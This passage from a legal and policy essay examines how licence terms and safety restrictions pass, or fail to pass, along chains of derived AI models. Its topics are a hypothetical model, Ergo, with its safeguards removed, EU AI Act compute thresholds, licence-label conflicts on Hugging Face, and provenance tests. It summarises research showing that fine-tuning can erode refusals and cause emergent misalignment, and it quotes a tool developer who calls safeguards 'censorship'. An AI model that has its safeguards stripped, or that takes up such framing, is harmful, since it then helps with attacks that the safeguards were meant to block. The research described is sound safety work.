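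Suppose B downloads Ergo, removes its safeguards and publishes the result. The new model is a modified copy of Ergo, so the difficulties with adapters and student models do not arise. B must include Amazon's licence with the model, which is easily done by uploading the licence file with the weights.

B has supplied the text of the terms but has still broken the ban on bypassing safeguards, because supplying the terms and obeying them are separate duties. If B accepted the licence when downloading Ergo, Amazon has a contract claim against B, subject to the doubts about pre-emption and damages that apply to other model licences.

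It is less clear whether C, who downloads the altered copy from B, breaches the licence. According to KIberblick, anyone who uses such a copy is in breach. C could answer that B had already bypassed the safeguards, leaving none for C to bypass. Amazon could reply that C knowingly runs the model without them each time. Amazon would first have to show that C had agreed to the licence. If C used the model to attack a company's network, C would also break the separate ban on such attacks, and probably the criminal law.

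A copy can also keep Ergo's safe behaviour without carrying its licence terms, as when B uploads an exact copy and labels it "MIT".

| What B publishes | Amazon's terms | C's duty to obey them | Safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy with the licence | Included | Yes, if C accepts them | Unchanged |
| Exact copy labelled "MIT" | Missing | Doubtful | Unchanged |
| Fine-tune for customer service, with the licence | Included | Yes, if C accepts them | May be weaker |
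| Copy with safeguards removed, with the licence | Included | Yes, if C accepts them | Largely or wholly gone |
| Student trained on Ergo's answers | Not required | None under Ergo's licence | Depends on the training examples |

### Safety loss from ordinary fine-tuning

B may weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. The best-known evidence is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with a seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They tested it with 330 harmful requests covering eleven categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. The share of requests that produced a seriously harmful answer rose from 0.3% before fine-tuning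 to 16.1% after.

That fine-tune could have come with Meta's full use policy, which would have forbidden users to do things that the model had become much more likely to help with.

Later work suggests that developers can avoid much of this loss. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on Alpaca and similar harmless collections. They varied training settings, including the number of examples in each training step and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. With better settings and no added safety examples, unsafe answers fell from 16% to about 5%, and the models remained about as useful. The researchers counted answers as unsafe if they lacked the stock phrases models use when they refuse. This is a crude test, since a model can refuse in other words or apologise and then help anyway.

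Refusals are only part of safe behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. Few developers would deliberately train a model to write insecure code without warning, but a company that fine-tunes a coding model on a large body of old code may not know how much of it is insecure.

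None of these studies tested Ergo, and the percentages depend on the model, the data and how the researchers scored the answers. But they show that a developer cannot assume the base model's safe behaviour has survived fine-tuning. Ergo's licence doesn't deal with this risk directly. It bans only deliberate bypassing of the safeguards, so a company that weakens them by accident has not broken the ban. The licence's duty to test applies to consequential decisions, such as those about credit or medicine.

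Chae and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a standard "safety card" to accompany each model. The card would list the models that influenced a descendant, the source of its safety training and the results of safety tests. They found that existing documentation often contains only a warning that a model may generate harmful content, with no explanation of how anyone tested it or when its safeguards fail. The test results would give C safety information that a copy of the licence does not contain, provided that B repeated the tests after fine-tuning.

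### The European Commission's compute test

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. These duties come from legislation, so they apply even if copyright does not protect the weights and no one has accepted a licence.

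The Act left it unclear when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission took the view that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. As an indication of such a change, the Commission chose a measure of computing:

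computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model

If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the second figure, the guidelines substitute 10²⁵ calculations for an original model with systemic risk and 10²³ for one without. The modifier's limit is then a third of the substituted figure.

Most descendants fall far below the line. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B is an example. Training the same model takes computing roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, and Alibaba had trained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion. DeepSeek's examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, and it used them at most three times:

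(3 × 4.3 billion) ÷ 18 trillion ≈ 0.07%

Adding the computing DeepSeek used to generate the examples would not bring the total anywhere near a third.

Composer 2 gives the opposite result. Cursor's own training accounted for about three quarters of the computing, which is about three times what Moonshot had used and nine times the Commission's threshold. If Cursor measured computing as the Commission does, it would probably count as the provider of Composer 2 in the EU. It could then have to provide documentation, even though it would have no obligations under a licence such as the GPL. Someone who modifies a model has duties only for the modification, so Cursor would not have to reconstruct Moonshot's records.

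The altered copies of Ergo almost certainly fall below the threshold, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing compared with training it. The test therefore covers Cursor's coding model but not a copy of Ergo that someone has altered to comply with harmful requests. The test makes some sense for documentation, because a developer who has done a lot of new training has more to document, but it is a poor measure of danger.

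Under the Commission's broader principle, a regulator could argue that a person who removed the safeguards from a very capable model became its provider, even if they used little computing. Removing safeguards can change a model's systemic risk, and the computing threshold is only indicative. But that person would have a strong reply, because the Commission set a numerical threshold so that developers could tell in advance whether they had new duties. An anonymous uploader may also be hard to find.

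### Use restrictions and the open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from two of the duties: preparing technical documentation and giving information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and summarise the training data.

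The Open Source Initiative would reject a licence that banned a model's use in medicine. The Commission's guidelines are more flexible and allow specific safety terms that limit use in areas where the model would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The terms must be proportionate, rest on objective criteria and not discriminate against people or groups. A narrow ban on using a model to attack computer systems could meet this standard. A long list of banned uses that included vague or merely undesirable ones would be less likely to meet it.

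Other restrictions disqualify a licence. The Commission's examples include limiting use to research or non-commercial purposes, and requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Ergo's rule for large hosting companies closely resembles the second example, so Amazon probably could not claim the exemption even if it deleted every safety term.

The ban on bypassing safeguards raises a separate difficulty because it limits *modification*, which an open-source licence has to permit. The Commission's allowance covers limits on *use*. Amazon could argue that people can still make almost any other change, but the guidelines do not clearly support such an exception.

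The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model with Ergo's 55 billion active weights would pass that threshold after training on about 30 trillion tokens, by the usual estimate of six calculations per active weight per token. The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever the licence permits.

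### The case for keeping the terms

A model's terms are still useful after its safeguards are removed, because a business can learn from them what the developer expected and tested. In its policy, for example, Amazon warns that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. A recruitment company that reads this knows it cannot rely on Amazon's testing, even if Amazon could never enforce the policy.

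The terms can also make it easier to have a model taken down. Under its content policy, Hugging Face has to decide whether an uploader designed an altered model for attacks, and uploaders can avoid the question by describing the model differently. Amazon's complaint would be simpler, because its licence forbids the alteration whatever the uploader intended. Google could not make the same complaint about an altered Gemma 4, because Apache 2.0 permits the change.

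Taking a model down will not stop a determined criminal from altering another copy. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but told Stokel-Walker that there is a difference between criminals doing the work themselves and a website offering the result to everyone. The case for removal is stronger for Ergo than for a small model that people can copy and run on a laptop. Removal still depends on Amazon asking and the host agreeing, and Meta's attempt to remove copies of its first Llama model shows how quickly it can become impractical.

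Terms may also help developers establish shared standards of conduct, though developers currently disagree about what those standards should be. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, calls safeguards "censorship" and argues that a model without them merely answers questions. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". A ban in a widely used licence puts some pressure on uploaders and hosts, but it also means that one company sets the rule for everyone else, a criticism of use policies that Chae and colleagues report. The ban may also deter researchers who want to alter a copy to study how safeguards fail, unless the developer gives them permission.

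Amazon will also rarely know whether people follow the rule. It can search Hugging Face for altered copies, but it has no similar way to find those on private servers.

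## Licence terms along chains of models on Hugging Face

Developers who fine-tune a model from Hugging Face often upload the result there, and other people then fine-tune that. At each upload, the developer can leave out the original licence terms. If every developer had a 90% chance of passing them on, the fifth upload in a chain would still include them only 59% of the time.

Many popular models have no use restrictions that their derivatives could drop. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026 had a permissive licence, usually Apache 2.0, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. The 21.2% excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample and have a use policy that is easy to miss. Including them would nearly double the figure.

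A model's download count did not indicate how well its developer had documented its risks. The researchers measured documentation by searching for keywords, which is a rough method. Their list for chemical, biological and nuclear risks included any word beginning with "capabilit", so a page that praised a model's coding capabilities could count as documenting those risks.

### Missing licence files

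Permissive licences still require people to keep the licence text and copyright notices. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether Hugging Face models include these texts and notices. They started with the 1.9 million models on the site in August 2025 and kept those with at least one "like", a declared training dataset and a known use in a GitHub application. From these, they selected chains whose dataset, model and application all had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label. A program searched the files of each dataset, model and application for at least 90% of the licence text and for a notice naming a copyright holder.

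| Material | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations, only seven had both the licence text and a notice. Information missed by the search explains little of the gap. When the researchers scanned every file of 364 models, they found only eight for which their usual method had missed all the licence information.

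The most likely explanation is that the two websites are designed differently. GitHub users expect to find a separate licence file, whereas Hugging Face users choose a licence label that appears on the model's page. One popular text-comparison model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has an Apache 2.0 label but no full copy of the licence. The audit found 907 applications that use this model, and none of their developers could have copied the licence text from the model's files.

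Jewitt and colleagues warn that reusing a model without its licence text and notices may fall outside the licence. That risk seems small when the model's owner chose the label, since an owner who advertised a model as "MIT" would struggle to argue that nobody had permission to use it. The risk is greater when someone else uploaded the model, because that person cannot grant the owner's rights by labelling it.

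The researchers also checked whether notices were carried over from models to the applications that used them. Where a model had both the licence text and a notice, the same notice appeared in the application in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). Notices from datasets appeared in 16 of the 58 models trained on those datasets.

These figures do not show how many developers broke a licence. An application on GitHub may not include a copy of the model, only code that downloads it from Hugging Face when the program runs. The MIT licence's notice rule covers only copies, so a developer who distributes only that code may not have to include a notice. The audit also did not measure how often a fine-tune keeps its base model's notice, which matters more for repeated fine-tuning.

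### Conflicting licence labels

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, did compare models with their base models. They studied 317,133 language models that were on Hugging Face in January 2025. They wrote each chain as a sequence of licence labels and merged repeats, so that Apache, Apache, MIT became "Apache → MIT". They recorded a conflict if a model's label changed in one of these ways:

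- from a non-commercial licence to one that allows commercial use;
- from a no-derivatives licence to any other;
- from a share-alike licence to any other;
- from a strong copyleft licence, such as the GPL, to a permissive one;
- from a permissive licence to a strong copyleft one;
- from a strong copyleft licence to one from another copyleft family;
- from a Llama or Gemma licence to one not written for AI;
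- from a RAIL licence to a non-RAIL one.

The 60,965 chains with declared licences contained 250 different sequences of licences, and 87 of these sequences (34.8%) had at least one conflict. Fewer than 10% of the chains had a conflict, because common sequences that break none of the rules account for more than 90% of them. Apache 2.0 was the only licence in 59% of the chains, and MIT was the only one in another 21.5%.

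The most common conflict was the loss of a non-commercial restriction, which accounted for 44.7% of recorded conflicts. For instance, 371 models belonged to chains that went from a non-commercial Creative Commons licence to Apache 2.0. Changes from a Llama or Gemma licence made up 19.3% of conflicts, and changes from a RAIL to a non-RAIL licence made up 5.3%.

Some of these changes may be lawful. Developers can generally include Apache 2.0 material in a GPLv3 project, but the rules count that as a conflict. The Open RAIL-M's flow-down clause lets a developer choose a different licence if it includes the use restrictions, and a label does not show whether it does. The study also kept only the most-downloaded parent of each merged model, so it could miss a conflict with another parent's licence.

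Ajibode and colleagues trained a program to predict a licence for the 188,976 models without a licence label, using each model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. With these predictions added, they found 131,356 chains and 419 different sequences, 154 of which (36.8%) contained a conflict.

The larger figures are much less reliable because the program predicted the right licence only 74.2% of the time in tests. If its errors were independent, it would get both licences right in only 55% of parent–child pairs where it had to predict both. A predicted licence is also just the label that similar models tend to have. It has no legal effect, because a developer who chose no licence did not grant the predicted one.

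### How researchers identify a model's parents

Most of this research relies on what uploaders declare. Jewitt and colleagues found that uploaders name a base model for 29.6% of models on Hugging Face and a training dataset for 7.1%. Some of the models with no declared base model were trained from scratch, but others have one that the uploader didn't declare.

To fill the gaps, Ajibode and colleagues searched model names, tags and documentation for words such as "lora", "4bit" and "distilled" to work out how each model was made. Longpre and colleagues instead paid trained annotators to research 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads.

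Researchers who trace these chains also have to decide which models count as descendants. In some of their analyses, Longpre and colleagues credit downloads of an adapted model, such as a fine-tuned or quantised one, to its base model. Fine-tuning and quantisation both start with the base model's weights, but BigScience's licence also covers a student model that learned from the original's outputs and contains none of its weights.

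The two approaches can produce different family trees. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on its own models' answers descends from Qwen alone if descent depends on weights, but also from DeepSeek's models if descent includes learning from outputs. A researcher who wants to know whose model people are running may reasonably prefer to trace only weights, but anyone checking compliance with BigScience's licence needs to trace learning from outputs too.

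Uploaders provide little of the information needed for that second tree. In a 2025 conference presentation, Duan and colleagues divided the recorded links between Hugging Face models into fine-tunes (50%), adapters (33%), quantised copies (10%) and merges (4%), but gave no figure for distillation. Ajibode and colleagues, who treat a teacher as a parent, found 547 models in chains that used only distillation, and their program's predictions raised the count to 5,023. The true number is very uncertain, and so is the number of student models whose developers ignored terms on a teacher's outputs.

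### A test that compares models' answers

If an uploader does not name a base model, other people can look for one by comparing how models behave. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, describe a test that needs only the models' outputs. It works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a pool of possible source models and collects thousands of unfinished sentences.
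2. The model under investigation and every candidate predict the next token of each sentence. The tester gives each candidate a distance of 1 − s for each sentence, where s is the similarity between its prediction and the investigated model's, from 0 to 1.
3. The tester averages each candidate's distances, subtracts the average for the whole pool and adjusts for how much the difference varies between sentences. The lowest score belongs to the closest candidate.
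4. To see whether chance could explain that score, the tester shuffles the distances among the candidates for each sentence and calculates the lowest score again. After 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the proportion that gave a score at least as low as the real one.
5. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, the tester lists the closest candidate as a likely source, removes it from the pool and repeats the process from step 3. Otherwise the test ends.

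Another version compares the meaning of the models' responses instead of single tokens. The researchers prove that, under certain statistical assumptions, the list includes every true source at least 95% of the time as the number of sentences grows.

They tested the method on 455 Hugging Face models with up to three billion weights. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the method's list included both 96% of the time and had 2.1 models on average. On a separate benchmark, both versions of the method identified the correct parents, or correctly found that there were none, more than 95% of the time. Older methods compared one pair of models at a time and did worse as the pool grew, because each extra candidate added another chance of a false match.

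There is less evidence for long chains. The similarity between a model and its ancestors fades over several generations, and the researchers had only 13 chains with three ancestors, too few to include in their main tests. IBM's Granite family, which has five generations, would be a harder case. The models they tested were also much smaller than Ergo or Kimi K2.5.

A close match between two models does not show which came first, because the distance between them is the same in either direction. Two fine-tunes of the same base model may also resemble each other even though neither descends from the other. An investigator would still need release dates or other evidence to establish descent, and could identify the true source only if it were among the models compared.

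| Descendant | What the test can identify |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tune | Usually its source, if the source is in the pool and only a generation or two back |
| Quantised copy | Probably its source, since quantisation changes behaviour little |
| Merged model | Possibly several parents, but the main benchmark tested chains, not merges |
| Adapter | Nothing by itself, because it gives no answers without a base model |
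| Student trained only on outputs | Unknown |
| Hosted fine-tune | Possibly its source, if the host allows enough suitable queries |

Qiu and colleagues define a source model as one that someone customised, for example by fine-tuning, quantising or changing its architecture. They do not mention distillation. A distilled model might match its teacher because it learned to imitate the teacher's answers, so a match would not prove that anyone had copied the teacher's weights, and whether someone did could decide a copyright claim.

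### The Central Kurdish speech models

Even when people know which models a model was derived from, they may not know where its licence terms came from. Asadpour (2026), in *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages*, examined three models that read Central Kurdish aloud. Researchers had fine-tuned them from F5-TTS, a speech model trained mainly on Chinese and English, using 35 hours of recordings from three people, two of them audiobook narrators.

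The researchers released the recordings and the models under CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and the sharing of adapted versions. Asadpour traces these restrictions to the F5-TTS weights, which already had a non-commercial term, and to the audiobooks' writers and narrators, who had allowed the use of their material under CC BY-NC-ND. The models' Hugging Face page gives neither reason and describes the models as based on the F5-TTS "architecture", which could suggest that the researchers borrowed the design but not the weights.

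The non-commercial term comes from F5-TTS, because the Kurdish models started as copies of its weights. It is less clear whether the recordings' ban on sharing adaptations had to extend to the models. If a speech model is an adaptation of the recordings it learned from, the researchers would have needed permission beyond CC BY-NC-ND to publish theirs. If it is not, the recordings' licence did not require the same ban on the models, though the researchers may have agreed to it separately with the writers and narrators.

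The next link in the chain is a web demonstration that someone else built with the models. Its documentation describes them as unmodified, but its code converts them to half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits. Engineers would normally still regard them as the same models, though Asadpour thinks a literal reading of the licence could make them modified versions.

The demonstration's developer has two good replies. First, CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 allows the technical changes needed to use a work in another format, and does not treat them as adaptations. Second, the licence forbids sharing adaptations but not making them, and if the demonstration runs on a server and sends users only speech, nobody receives the converted weights. Someone who published a half-precision copy for phones could rely only on the first reply, and might have to show that the conversion was necessary and not just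 convenient.

Larger changes are riskier. A developer who fine-tuned the models for another Kurdish dialect and published the result would probably breach the licence. Scientists who retrained the models to check the original findings could not safely publish their versions either. The models' software mishandles unbroken numbers of nine or more digits, and Asadpour says it is unclear whether outsiders may publish a corrected version.

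Asadpour recommends separate licences for the recordings, transcripts, weights and code, with a note explaining who required each term. The researchers could also ask the writers and narrators to allow non-commercial adaptations of the models while keeping the current terms on the recordings. This would take little effort, but F5-TTS's ban on commercial use would still apply.

### Standard licences, lineage records and the host

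Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models. It attaches a use policy to the licence, so anyone who passes on the full text also passes on the policy. It permits distillation, but the name of a model trained on the original's outputs must begin with the original's name. The draft also keeps Apache's exclusion for works that "remain separable" from the original. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an adapter published in its own file. The Eclipse drafters faced the same uncertainty.

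Standard terms like these or the ModelGo licences may be easier to compare, but they would not stop people from leaving out the licence text. MIT and Apache 2.0 are already very standard, yet most of the models in Jewitt and colleagues' audit lacked the text.

Machine-readable records of a model's parents address that problem more directly. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosts automatically pass such records from each model to its descendants, and that developers cryptographically sign their documentation. A signature lets readers check who wrote a document and whether anyone has altered it, but a developer can still sign a document that leaves out a teacher model.

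Hosts could recover some information about a model's origin from its files. The configuration file of a chatbot called rockchatbot, for example, lists Microsoft's DialoGPT-small as the model its developer started from. Ajibode and colleagues recommend that Hugging Face read these files when people upload models and check automatically for licence conflicts. Uploaders can delete the line to hide a model's origin, but many records are probably missing because of carelessness.

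Hugging Face is in the best position to fix the omissions that Jewitt and colleagues found. When an uploader names a base model, the site could copy that model's licence and notices into the new upload and ask the uploader to explain any change of licence label. It should not block the upload, since some apparent conflicts are lawful. This would not help when uploaders leave the base-model field blank. In those cases, the site could use a test like Qiu and colleagues' when someone complains, but testing every upload against every possible parent would be expensive.

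Chae and colleagues also want hosts to remove or restrict models that people repeatedly misuse. That requires much more judgement than copying a licence file, and Hugging Face has removed altered models inconsistently.

A host should not copy safety results from one model to the next as automatically as it could copy a licence. Chae and colleagues propose requiring anyone who fine-tunes a model to update or replace its safety card.
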